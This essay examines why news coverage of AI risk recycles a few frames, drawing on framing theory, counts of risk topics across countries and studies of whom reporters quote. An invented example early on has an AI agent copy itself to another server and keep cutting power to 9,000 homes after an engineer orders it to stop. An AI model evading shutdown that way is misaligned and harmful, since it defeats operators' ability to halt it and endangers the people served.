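# Why news coverage of AI risk keeps returning to the same few frames

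## What is a frame, and what does it mean to recycle one?

News coverage of AI risk reports on ways artificial intelligence may harm people, from hiring software that turns down women to machines that wipe out humanity. A common complaint is that outlets keep telling the same few stories and quoting the same people, sometimes in the same words. Researchers who study journalism can check whether this is true, mainly by using the idea of a frame. A frame is a way of telling a story that selects what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what should be done.

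Much of this research starts from a definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", where salient means easier to notice, understand or remember. The four functions of frames are to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American foreign news during the cold war presented a civil war abroad as the problem, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned their actions as atheistic aggression, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, though many perform none, and an article may leave out one or two.

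Entman uses an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show how much selection can affect people's choices. They told people that a disease would kill 600 and asked them to choose between a programme with a guaranteed result and a gamble. 72 percent chose the guaranteed result when it was described as 200 people saved, but 22 percent chose it when the same result was described as 400 people dead.

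*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) repeats a distinction between equivalence frames, which present the same information in different ways, and emphasis frames, which highlight different parts of a story. Arguments about AI coverage are mostly about emphasis, which makes them harder to settle, because two reporters who emphasise different facts have not told their readers quite the same thing.

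### One incident, three stories

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to schedule repairs and switch off power lines while crews work on them. One Saturday night an engineer orders the agent to stop. But the agent has already started a second copy of its job on another server, and the copy never receives the order. It goes on switching off lines for forty minutes, and nine thousand homes lose power. The supplier's own testers had reported the fault in the stop command two months earlier, but the supplier rushed the product out anyway because a Chinese competitor was about to sell a cheaper one.

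All of this is invented. A reporter could write it up as a story about loss of control:

> An AI system copied itself and kept running after an engineer tried to shut it down on Saturday, blacking out 9,000 homes. Researchers have long warned that such systems may escape their makers' control, and they call building them a gamble. They want a halt to more powerful models until someone can prove that the off switch works.

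Or about corporate negligence:

> A software company knew for two months that its off switch was faulty, and sold the product anyway. On Saturday 9,000 households lost power. Consumer groups called the release reckless and want the regulator to fine the company.

Or about a race with a rival country:

> Saturday's blackout is a setback in the contest with China to supply the world's power grids. The company had hurried to get ahead of a cheaper Chinese system. Industry leaders said losing this market would be far worse than one bad night, and asked Washington for money for testing instead of new rules.

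| | Loss of control | Corporate negligence | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A machine that goes on after the order to stop | A faulty product on the market | Lost ground against China |
| Cause | The nature of advanced AI | Managers who ignored their testers | Pressure from a foreign competitor |
| Judgement | Building such systems is a gamble | The company was reckless | Falling behind is worse than an accident |
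| Remedy | Halt more powerful models | Fine the company | Public money, no new rules |

None of the three versions gets a fact about the night wrong. Framing is not the same as false spin, as the communication scholar Nisbet (2009) points out in *Communicating Climate Change*, and everyone who explains a public issue does it. The versions differ mostly in what they leave out. The loss-of-control story omits the testers' report, the negligence story omits the second copy of the program, and a reader of only one would have no reason to notice the gap. Entman thinks such omissions may guide an audience as much as anything on the page.

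The usual rules of balance do little about this. If a reporter added the supplier's denial to the negligence story, it would still be about negligence. Entman likewise distinguishes between scattering some opposing facts through a text and challenging its frame.

A frame also doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Nisbet notes that the same frame can hold arguments for, against or neutral on an issue. American conservatives used economic consequences to argue against action on climate change, and environmentalists later used them to argue for it by talking about green jobs. In the blackout case, a senator could fully accept the race story and still conclude that the country needs much stricter testing, because nobody abroad will buy a grid system that fails.

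### Three kinds of sameness

To recycle a frame is to report a new event using a frame already in circulation. Some of this is unavoidable. Entman even suggests that a culture might be defined as the stock of frames its members commonly use, and a reporter with two hours to explain a blackout will use one of those. So reusing old frames is not in itself a fault in AI stories. It is open to serious criticism only if reporters use just a few of the available frames, or apply them where the facts would support others just as well.

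It also has to specify what exactly is the same, because outlets can resemble one another in at least three ways.

Topic convergence means that outlets cover the same subject. If every national newspaper leads with the blackout on Monday, that is topic convergence, even if one paper blames the supplier and another blames China. The amount of coverage may matter by itself. In a retrospective on nuclear power coverage, the Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted the public affairs professor Alan Mazur, who wrote that opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". If he is right, this would happen whatever frame the reporters chose.

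Text convergence means that outlets print the same words. If two hundred websites carry one 300-word account of the blackout, a computer can find the match in seconds. Their readers also get the same frame, unless an editor has written a new headline or added paragraphs. But somebody chose that frame only once, so a researcher who counts every copy as a separate decision will overstate how much journalists agree.

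Frame convergence means that outlets define a problem in the same way, even if no two of their sentences match. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 war with Iraq. The news presented competing facts and evaluations on whether to go to war at once or try sanctions first and probably go to war later. But the coverage was uniform on the problem, its cause and the moral judgement. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because hardly anyone powerful was arguing for it. A researcher who looked only for disagreement would have called this coverage diverse.

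People often treat evidence for one of these as proof of another. A chart showing a spike in stories about AI and extinction is evidence only about topic, because some of those stories may well attack the whole idea. Copied text is better evidence, but only about the outlets that copied it. To show frame convergence, someone has to read the stories, or train a program to approximate that reading, and record how each one fills in Entman's four functions.

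Four terms from journalism research also help to separate the causes. A news agency, or wire, is an organisation such as AP or Reuters that sells finished stories to many outlets. An information subsidy is ready-made material that a source gives journalists free, which makes its version of a story the cheapest to publish. Churnalism is the publishing of press releases or agency copy with little or no added reporting or checking. Agenda setting is the influence of coverage on which issues people or other outlets regard as important. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) gives a version in which the more prominently the news covers an issue, the more it stands out to audiences. Agency copy and churnalism directly produce matching text. Agenda setting concerns topics, so it could put the blackout on every front page even if editors disagreed about what went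 wrong.

### A working list

Five storylines seem to come back often in news about AI risk. In the loss-of-control frame, AI escapes its makers, with outcomes up to human extinction. In the job-loss frame, it takes over paid work on a huge scale, faster than people can find something else to do. The race frame makes AI a contest between companies or countries that nobody can afford to lose. The insider frame has a person at its centre, someone from inside an AI company who raises the alarm about it. In the present-harms frame the danger lies in what AI already does, such as bias, surveillance, lost work or pollution. (Nguyen and Hekman sort the risks that have already emerged into biased data, surveillance, disinformation, and cyber-war and cyber-crime, and say that the list is incomplete.)

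This is a working list that counts of real coverage may correct, and it already has some weak points. The insider storyline barely meets Entman's test for a frame. It supplies a speaker and a judgement (the company cannot be trusted) but does not specify the problem, so an insider can appear in a story about extinction or in one about stolen data. Job loss overlaps with present harms once the layoffs have happened. Corporate negligence has no entry of its own, although it worked as a frame for the blackout.

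Researchers can also mistake a topic for a frame. "AI and jobs" is a topic, and it becomes a frame when a writer adds who is to blame for the job losses and what anyone should do about them. Graves-Sandriman complains that some researchers say they are identifying frames but then list topics, and cites Nguyen and Hekman among the examples. Nguyen and Hekman used a program to group 3,098 articles by vocabulary, then identified the frames from the most common words in each group. The problem with this method is that articles about AI in hospitals will share many words whether their writers are thrilled or appalled.

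### The nuclear precedent

Several items on the list predate the current wave of AI. The standard comparison is nuclear power. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani described several competing "packages" of interpretation. *Framing Nuclearity* (Mažeikienė, Kasperiūnienė and Tandzegolskienė, 2021) lists them: progress, in which nuclear power stands for technical development and economic growth; runaway, in which the technology has escaped control; soft paths, which favours gentler sources of energy; not cost-effective; and devil's bargain, which is ambivalent.

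Nisbet describes how the balance between such frames shifted in the United States. For about two decades, officials and the press presented nuclear energy almost entirely as progress, with slogans such as "atoms for peace". American presidents also promoted reactor exports as a way to win allies against the Soviet Union. In the mid-1970s, consumer advocates began to describe the industry as a powerful special interest that answered to nobody, which is an accountability frame. In 1979, the film *The China Syndrome* portrayed a secretive and incompetent energy company whose reactor comes close to a meltdown. Less than two weeks after its release, a reactor accident occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and *Time* put the plant on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare".

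Both frames, accountability and runaway technology, were already around before the accident, and reporters used them to explain it. A year after that article, in Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, Nisbet found that several of the opposing frames from the 1970s still resonated, with campaigners still arguing from runaway danger, cost and lax regulators. Nisbet's history is a short narrative that doesn't count stories, so it is decent evidence that the frames existed but much weaker evidence of how far they dominated.

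Researchers used the nuclear study and later work on biotechnology to build a general list of frames that recur across science controversies. Nisbet and Scheufele's version, *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, includes social progress, economic development and competitiveness, morality, scientific uncertainty, public accountability, a third way between two camps, and "Pandora's box / Frankenstein's monster / runaway science". The last frame covers both calls for precaution against catastrophe and the fatalistic feeling that the path is chosen and there is no turning back.

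The loss-of-control frame is the older runaway frame applied to AI. The race frame is the competitiveness frame, which Nisbet and Scheufele already describe as local, national or global. The insider frame and much of the present-harms frame fit under accountability, which covers who owns a technology and who abuses it. Mass job loss has no obvious place among these older frames, but it has precedents elsewhere. In a 2019 study of fiction and non-fiction, summarised by Nguyen and Hekman, Cave and Dihal found four recurring pairs of hopes and fears about AI. Two of the fears are obsolescence and uprising.

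The typology's apparent success is somewhat suspect, because categories as broad as "morality" or "accountability" will fit some part of any controversy. A researcher who looks for old frames in AI coverage is therefore bound to find them. However, the typology can fail, which counts in its favour. Nisbet reports that a new public health frame, with talk of asthma and heat stroke, developed around climate change, and that the general list had not predicted it.

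### What carried over to generative AI

Graves-Sandriman tries to avoid the problem by fixing the questions and leaving the answers open. Graves-Sandriman's model has four categories: how the news conceptualises a technology, what it presents as new, what using the technology is like, and how the news evaluates it. Within each category, the researcher looks for whatever frames are there. Graves-Sandriman first used the model on extended reality (such as virtual and augmented reality headsets), and then on British news about big data (248 articles from 2011 to 2023) and generative AI (240 articles from March to December 2023). Graves-Sandriman read twenty articles from each set closely, listed telling words, searched all the articles for them, and discarded the hits where the context changed the meaning.

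Coverage of big data and generative AI shared four frames: Advanced, Revolutionary, Important, and Beneficial Yet Risky. Words that mark a technology as revolutionary appeared in 32.1 percent of the big data articles and 63.8 percent of the generative AI articles. Some of the overlap may exist only because the two subjects are closely related, since developers train AI on very large data sets. Extended reality is less closely related, but its coverage shared the Important frame, a version of Advanced, and Easy to Use. Human-Like, which appeared in 14.6 percent of the generative AI articles, was the one frame about the nature of the technology that big data coverage lacked.

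These are frames in a looser sense than Entman's. "Revolutionary" includes neither a culprit nor a remedy, and Graves-Sandriman treats Entman's four functions as four types of frame, whereas Entman describes them as four things that one frame can do. The model mostly picks up the customary way of introducing a new technology to the public, much of it flattering. Graves-Sandriman remarks that frames such as Revolutionary and Easy to Use serve the companies that sell the product. Beneficial Yet Risky is the closest to the older debates and closely resembles the devil's bargain of the nuclear years. Loss of control is not on the list of frames. The existential threat from AI is one of the two main concerns in these articles, alongside misinformation, but Graves-Sandriman files it under Beneficial Yet Risky, where writers often set risks beside rewards.

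## How narrow is coverage of AI risk?

The most direct count so far of the risks mentioned in AI news shows little sign that a few storylines crowd out the rest. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports 36,793 negative impacts of AI in 12,385 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The impacts covered many kinds of harm, and the mix differed by country and by the politics of the outlet.

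### Seven kinds of risk in six countries

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, did most of the reading. It picked out the articles that described an effect of an AI system on people or society, summarised each negative effect in a sentence, and then placed each summary in one of seven risk domains. The domains come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. Allaham and colleagues sorted 300 of the impacts by hand as a check, and the model did well against them, with an average F1 score of 0.90. (An F1 score combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.)

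The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that report on each domain. An article can count in several domains, so the columns add up to more than 100.

| Risk domain | United States | Britain | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
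| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The share of articles that mention socioeconomic and environmental risks ranges from 25.1 percent in Israel to 44.6 percent in South Africa. These are the most often mentioned risks in South Africa and the United States, while malicious use is mentioned most in the other four countries. Human-computer interaction, which includes relying too much on a chatbot, is mentioned least in all six. Coverage differs between countries by more than chance would readily explain in every risk domain except privacy and security. No domain appears in half the articles in any country, and the average American article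 mentions about one and a half domains.

Readers of these outlets heard about many different dangers, but the domains are very wide. The socioeconomic domain includes job losses, inequality, the concentration of power, weak regulation, environmental damage and the race between AI developers. Job loss and the race were separate on the working list of five storylines but are counted together here. Loss of control is in the same domain as chatbots that make silly mistakes, so the 20 percent for the United States is not the share of articles about AI escaping its makers.

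A domain is also a topic rather than a frame, so a story that blames layoffs on greedy managers and one that calls them a necessary sacrifice for progress each count once under socioeconomic risks. Allaham and colleagues acknowledge this and leave framing to later research.

The count reveals one gap in the working list, which has no storyline for malicious use such as fraud, deepfakes, cyberattacks and propaganda. Malicious use ranks first or second in all six countries. The present-harms frame covers some of these stories, but the culprit in that frame is usually the company that built or deployed the system, rather than a criminal such as a voice-cloning scammer.

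### The same risk on the left and the right

For the American articles, Allaham and colleagues also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-biased outlets reported on socioeconomic and environmental risks in 25.7 percent of their articles, compared with between 35 and 41 percent for every other group. Right-centre outlets such as *Forbes* and *Fortune* covered these risks most often, in 40.2 percent of their articles. Right-biased outlets had the highest share of articles on malicious use (43.1 percent, against 36.2 percent for left-biased outlets) and on discrimination and toxicity (36.1 percent against 24.9).

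These shares understate the disagreement, because the two sides often meant opposite things by the same risk. In coverage of malicious use, right-biased outlets worried that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda and remove conservative views from the internet. Left-biased outlets worried that AI would spread far-right content and help conspiracy theorists make baseless claims about voter fraud. In coverage of discrimination, the right complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of color, and the left reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition match. The outlets covered the same topics through very different frames, disagreeing about who was doing the harm and to whom.

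Coverage of safety was similarly divided. Left-biased outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots with crude guardrails, while right-biased outlets concentrated on extinction and the loss of control over civilization.

However, the right-biased group makes up 5.8 percent of the American sample, or roughly 460 articles. Five websites supplied 430 of them: Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post. Several of these publish more opinion than reporting, and NewsBusters exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, so one would expect it to complain that chatbots prefer left-wing outlets. Such sites may differ from *The New York Times* as much because they favour commentary over news as because they lean right. The quoted phrases are also only examples, and Allaham and colleagues did not count how often each side used such language.

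### What never reached the count

GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world, returned 921,057 links for 40 AI-related keywords. Allaham and colleagues kept only the 178,172 links to sites on a list of news outlets from the research platform Media Cloud. One purpose of this filter was to keep out press release distributors such as PR Newswire, but it dropped every site missing from the list, whatever the site published. The 81 percent of links it removed therefore can't be used to estimate the share of press releases in AI news.

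A program then downloaded 31,252 of the articles, or 17.5 percent. The others had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. The resulting sample leans towards free sites that publish a lot. *Forbes*, for example, supplied 836 of the American articles, while *The New York Times* supplied 366. The sample may well understate the variety of coverage, because subscription-funded papers can often afford more original reporting.

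The comparison is weakest for the smaller countries. Israel contributed 266 articles, 71 percent of them from the *Jerusalem Post*, and South Africa contributed 206, 72 percent of them from the *Daily Maverick*. The most striking contrast in the table, between 25.1 and 44.6 percent, is therefore largely between two newspapers. The comparison between the United States (7,983 articles) and Britain (2,114) is much more reliable, and the differences are mostly small. The largest is seven points, for malicious use.

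### More countries, less difference

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) ran a similar count on 27 countries, using different categories. They found 47,731 negative impacts in 16,312 articles. Societal risks appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent, cognitive risks (such as over-reliance and harm to mental health) in 14.2 percent, content safety risks in 8.3 percent, existential risks in 7.2 percent and environmental risks in 1.9 percent.

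The researchers stress how similar the coverage is across the six world regions they compared. Societal risks came first and legal risks second in every region. They suggest that outside forces, such as the tech industry's influence or shared ideas about what counts as news, may be making the English-language media more uniform. Of all the counts, this one comes closest to supporting the complaint about recycled stories.

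But that support is weak. The model's average F1 score in this study was only 0.60, and Allaham and colleagues kept only the six of twelve categories that it detected reasonably often. One of the dropped categories covered power and its structure, and critical coverage may differ most from place to place on that subject. "Societal risks" also includes election deception, job losses, unstable financial markets and damage to journalism, and a category that broad will rank first almost anywhere.

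The two studies also use the same database and cover the same period, so they probably share many articles. One emphasises differences between countries and the other emphasises similarity between regions, but much of that contrast comes from how the researchers defined their categories.

Existential risk was a regular subject of coverage between 2022 and 2024, but far from a dominant one. It appeared in about 7 percent of articles. Among regions, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 percent. Right-biased outlets mentioned it more often than left-biased ones (9.1 percent against 6.8).

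The environment hardly featured, which the broad "socioeconomic and environmental" domain of the six-country study had concealed. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found something similar in more recent data. He searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026, and AI appeared in about 10 percent of all stories. AI and climate change appeared together in about 0.05 percent, or roughly one AI story in 200. (A story about data centres and electricity bills need not use the words "climate change", so this probably understates the attention to AI's footprint.)

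### Caution in the big papers

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found little hype or doom in three elite American dailies, which counts against another version of the complaint, that journalists swing between the two. They studied 208 articles that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand.

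Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent, but the newspapers differed a lot. At the *Journal*, 58 percent of articles mainly presented benefits and 27 percent mainly costs. At the *Post*, 29 percent mainly presented benefits and 50 percent mainly costs, with the *Times* in between. The balance also varied with the people an article quoted.

The most common drawback, mentioned in 53 percent of the 208 articles, was that AI did not work very well. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27 percent, and concerns about bias and inequality in 25 percent. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Language about disappointment was more common than hype.

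The working list also lacks the storyline of AI as a letdown. That storyline may have been peculiar to that year, since coverage had dipped and the systems of the time were clumsy. Vicsek and colleagues think catastrophic narratives grew after ChatGPT, so their results show that elite newspapers can cover AI soberly, but the results are poor evidence of what those newspapers print now.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) looked at a later period and four regions: North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their 12,924 articles come from twelve English-language outlets and run from January 2022 to September 2024. Of these, 8,924 are about AI and the other 4,000 are for comparison. They used two language models to state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to keywords. North American morals leaned towards words such as *skepticism*, *risk*, *exploitation*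 and *greed*, and away from *prosperity*, *progress* and *cooperation*.

North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than AI articles from elsewhere. Piper and Pearman asked whether this reflected concern about AI or a generally negative tone in North American news. They estimated that 33.1 percent of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent elsewhere. But the North American comparison articles were even more negative, at 40.8 percent. When they adjusted for sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5.0 points.

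If that is right, much of the caution comes from how reporters in the region tend to tell stories, and it would appear in their coverage of almost any subject. Reporters would then be reusing a tone, which is a different kind of recycling from the one critics usually have in mind.

The measurements leave room for doubt. The list of cautionary keywords includes *trust*, *safety* and *transparency*, so a flattering article about a company's responsible AI could count as cautionary. The published sentiment prompts ask how AI comes across in the story, which doesn't suit articles on other subjects. If Piper and Pearman used those prompts on the comparison articles too, the 40.8 percent is an unreliable measure of how negative news coverage is in general. Caution about AI consists partly of portraying it negatively, so adjusting for negative portrayal also removes some of the caution being measured.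 The regions also differ in more than journalistic habit, since one of the two outlets for China is *China Daily*, which the Chinese Communist Party owns.

More recent samples are not especially negative either. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) covers 498 articles about AI in Danish companies, 47 percent of which its coders rated positive. Sanchis's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) reports the same share for 6,006 articles from 500 outlets worldwide in the first half of 2026, although positive coverage had fallen by ten points since 2025 and negative coverage had risen by fifteen. Sanchis works for CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients, so these figures should be treated more cautiously than the academic ones. General ethical concerns made up 32 percent of the total, and no other objection to AI exceeded 13 percent. Job losses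 were the most common of these other objections, followed by monopoly power, military use and privacy.

### Peaks and prominence

These figures are averages over months or years, so they can hide a very repetitive week. The six-country study covers 34 months, or about 148 weeks. If the amount of AI news were the same every week, a single story could account for all of it in one week and add less than one percentage point to its share of the total. People who followed the news that week would remember the coverage as more repetitive than the average suggests.

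Some evidence suggests that attention moves in this way. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports of AI harm into 14 themes. Some took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. Sanchis likewise found that worries about the loss of human oversight dominated the perceived risks in 2025, and that cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons took over in early 2026. So coverage could be varied over two years and still be narrow in any given month.

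Most of these samples end in 2024 or earlier, and the latest end in June 2026. They therefore cannot show how narrow coverage was in September 2026, when one researcher's resignation became the month's main AI story.

The counts also ignore prominence. A front-page story about extinction and a paragraph on extinction near the end of a business article each add one to the total. Headlines are a rough measure of prominence, because many people read nothing else. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), from the University of Málaga, covers 1,682 AI headlines in ten European and American newspapers, 273 from the six months before the launch of ChatGPT and 1,409 from the six months after. The researchers scored each headline for "AI anxiety", the feeling that AI is an alien force independent of humans. After the launch, the average score rose by 61 percent in regional papers and fell by 7 percent in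 national ones.

The index has a reliability score of 0.587, below the 0.7 that researchers usually hope for. But the split is still a reason not to judge the press by its most famous newspapers, as Vicsek and colleagues had to, because alarm may have grown mostly in newspapers that few researchers read.

### Causes and remedies

Coverage could also list dozens of harms but offer only a couple of explanations and remedies. João Magalhães and Rik Smit make a similar argument about coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they describe the coverage as a drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI and journalists also take part. They reject the idea that the papers simply hyped the technology. All three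 papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

The papers shared a sense of "open-ended technological inevitability," in which AI is coming whatever anyone does and only its course is uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The pattern resembles Entman's example of the debate before the 1991 Iraq war, where the news was full of disagreement but left out negotiation.

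This is an interpretation of three newspapers, and another reader might find less inevitability in them. The period also includes March 2023, when an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems received heavy coverage, so the idea of stopping was discussed. Still, a reporter can cover such a call as another dramatic event while writing everything else as if AI were bound to arrive.

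The Danish report, which deals with a much more ordinary setting, also suggests that coverage is narrow. It recommends that journalists give more space to companies that do not use AI, and to AI's barriers and limitations. The leading narratives in Sanchis's sample all presuppose that AI will spread. They present it as a productivity miracle, a technology that needs guardrails, a trusted partner and an arms race.

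In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the kind of close coding that would test this to study American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. They described seven frames using Entman's four functions, and two people then marked which frames appeared in 100 articles. After two rounds, the coders agreed on 95 percent of their decisions. Language models consistently did worse than the people, and in some tasks worse than smaller models trained on hand-labelled articles. Newer models may have closed some of that gap, but researchers would still have to check them against human readers.

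The big counts of AI news stick to kinds of harm partly because these are easier to identify than how an article presents the harm. Readers can tell fairly easily whether an article mentions job losses, but deciding whether it treats them as a choice by management or as something outside anyone's control takes interpretation, and careful readers can disagree. Large-scale research on how people talk about AI is also still a small field, as *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) points out.

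Kunjar and colleagues first deleted nearly identical articles to make their sample as varied as possible. That is sensible for discovering frames, but a study of recycling in AI news would need to keep the copies and record where each one came from, because they are the evidence of text convergence.

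## Who gets to say what the danger is?

Coverage may also narrow because reporters keep calling the same people. Most sources provide facts and also explain what kind of problem those facts belong to, and a reporter in a hurry may build the whole story on that explanation.

Suppose a reporter has until two o'clock on Sunday to write about the invented blackout, in which an AI agent kept switching off power lines after an engineer told it to stop. Her editor won't print her own guess, so she needs someone credible to explain what happened. A researcher who studies loss of control would talk about systems that resist shutdown. A product liability lawyer would ask who knew about the faulty stop command, and a software lobbyist would bring up China. All three might be honest and well informed, but she has time for perhaps two calls. She rings the researcher first because he gave her a good quote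 last month. His answer shapes whom she calls next and what she asks. By Monday, reporters elsewhere have found his name in her article and are ringing him too.

British technology journalists described several of these steps in interviews for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a study with data up to September 2019. Finding a new source takes time, and the new person may not say anything usable. One journalist said that once reporters find somebody with "a plausible manner", they stick to that person "for maybe too long". Some admitted reusing quotes from other outlets' articles or press releases, so one appearance in the news leads to several more. The interviews explain why reporters go back to the same people, but not how often reporters adopt those people's definition of the problem.

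### Indexing

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Bennett proposed the indexing hypothesis, which holds that journalists at leading news organisations match the range of views in their stories and editorials to the range in mainstream government debate. People outside government get a respectful hearing mostly when officials are already voicing similar opinions. Otherwise they tend to appear in stories about protests or law-breaking, which put them in a bad light. Bennett thinks editors apply this rule unconsciously and "just know" what counts as news.

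He tested the idea on *New York Times* coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Between January 1983 and October 1986, the paper's news stories contained 889 opinions on the policy. American officials and government bodies supplied 604, and Americans outside government supplied 139. Many of those 139 came from candidates in the 1984 presidential primaries.

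By 1986, the House of Representatives had resisted military aid for three years, with a solid majority of the public on its side. That year, President Reagan and his allies accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism, and the opposition in the House collapsed. Polls still showed a strong majority against the policy, but opposition from outside government almost disappeared from the *Times*, apart from a few regular columnists. Some of the paper's editorials even encouraged the policy. Because the *Times* had a liberal reputation, this was a hard case for the hypothesis, and the findings supported it. However, the case covers only one newspaper and one policy, and Bennett's coders worked from the summaries in the paper's index instead of the full articles.

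Indexing also predicts that when insiders disagree, reporters can quote a wider range of outsiders, because more opinions have a powerful backer. If official opinion falls into disarray, Bennett expects the usual way of telling the story to break down, which lets in unusual accounts from unfamiliar speakers. However, journalists pay most attention to factions likely to affect the outcome, so a view that no such faction holds will mostly stay out of the news, even during a fierce argument.

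The political scientists John Zaller and Dennis Chiu studied 42 foreign policy crises from 1945 to 1999. According to the Duck of Minerva's *Government's Little Helper*, they distinguished "source indexing", in which news follows the range of opinion among leading officials, from "power indexing", in which it favours the people best able to predict what will happen next.

Both ideas are about governments, so applying them to AI means counting company heads and famous researchers as insiders alongside officials. Bennett did not test that. Power indexing applies to AI fairly easily, since the head of an AI company knows what it plans to release next month and a law professor usually doesn't. Applying the ideas to other countries is more doubtful. *Unamerican Views*, an article on relations between press and state, argues that American models such as indexing do not apply to the rest of the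 world.

AI insiders disagree about the danger. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most famous researchers, signed it. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* also reported that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought such warnings were overblown. He wrote that the most common reaction among AI researchers was "face palming".

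So indexing predicts heavy coverage of a loud public argument about extinction, with a prizewinner on each side, and much less coverage of questions that neither side is raising. A newspaper could follow the dispute between Hinton and LeCun for weeks without asking whether a benefits office should use AI to assess claims at all.

### Whom reporters quote

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Most of the articles were tied to industry concerns. According to the Reuters Institute, industry accounted for 33 percent of the distinct sources in the coverage, more than any other group, and academics for 17 percent. These percentages don't measure how many articles relied on industry sources.

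A more recent American figure is twice as high. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, Tech Policy Press, 2024) studied AI articles in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry, and the rest came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Only 3.5 percent of the people the articles mentioned were from civil society organisations.

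The two figures don't establish a trend, because one covers six British outlets and the other a single American newspaper over three months. Barakat also does not give the number of articles. Her sample includes stories about technology companies themselves, such as a report that a judge dismissed a lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social network, against a group that researches online hate. Any report of that case would have to mention X and probably Musk. Reporters quote some company people because they are the subject of the story and others because they are supposed to know how dangerous AI is. The 67 percent includes both groups, but only the second tells us much about who defines the danger.

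Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) came closer to measuring this in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*. They studied 1,588 articles from November 2020 to November 2022, drawn from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. For each frame in an article, coders recorded who voiced it. The researchers call this "standing", meaning that a person speaks in the news as well as being spoken about. A program also counted the people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence.

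| Speaker | Share of frames, coded by hand (%) | Share of actors, counted by program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6 | 14.6 |
| Business | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| Scientists | 11.5 | 20.8 |
| Politicians | 3.2 | 32.8 |

The program put politicians first because it could not distinguish a politician who explains AI from one who merely does something in the article. It also missed most of the journalists because they seldom name themselves. The hand coding is more reliable, and it shows a much smaller role for industry than Barakat's figure suggests. Business voiced about 36 percent of the frames that did not come from journalists, and scientists voiced about 31 percent.

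It is also a problem for the idea that sources supply the frames, because journalists voiced almost two-thirds of them in their own words. They may have picked up these frames in interviews and written them up without attribution, as the reporter in the blackout example might, or they may already have had them. We can't tell which by counting speakers in the finished article.

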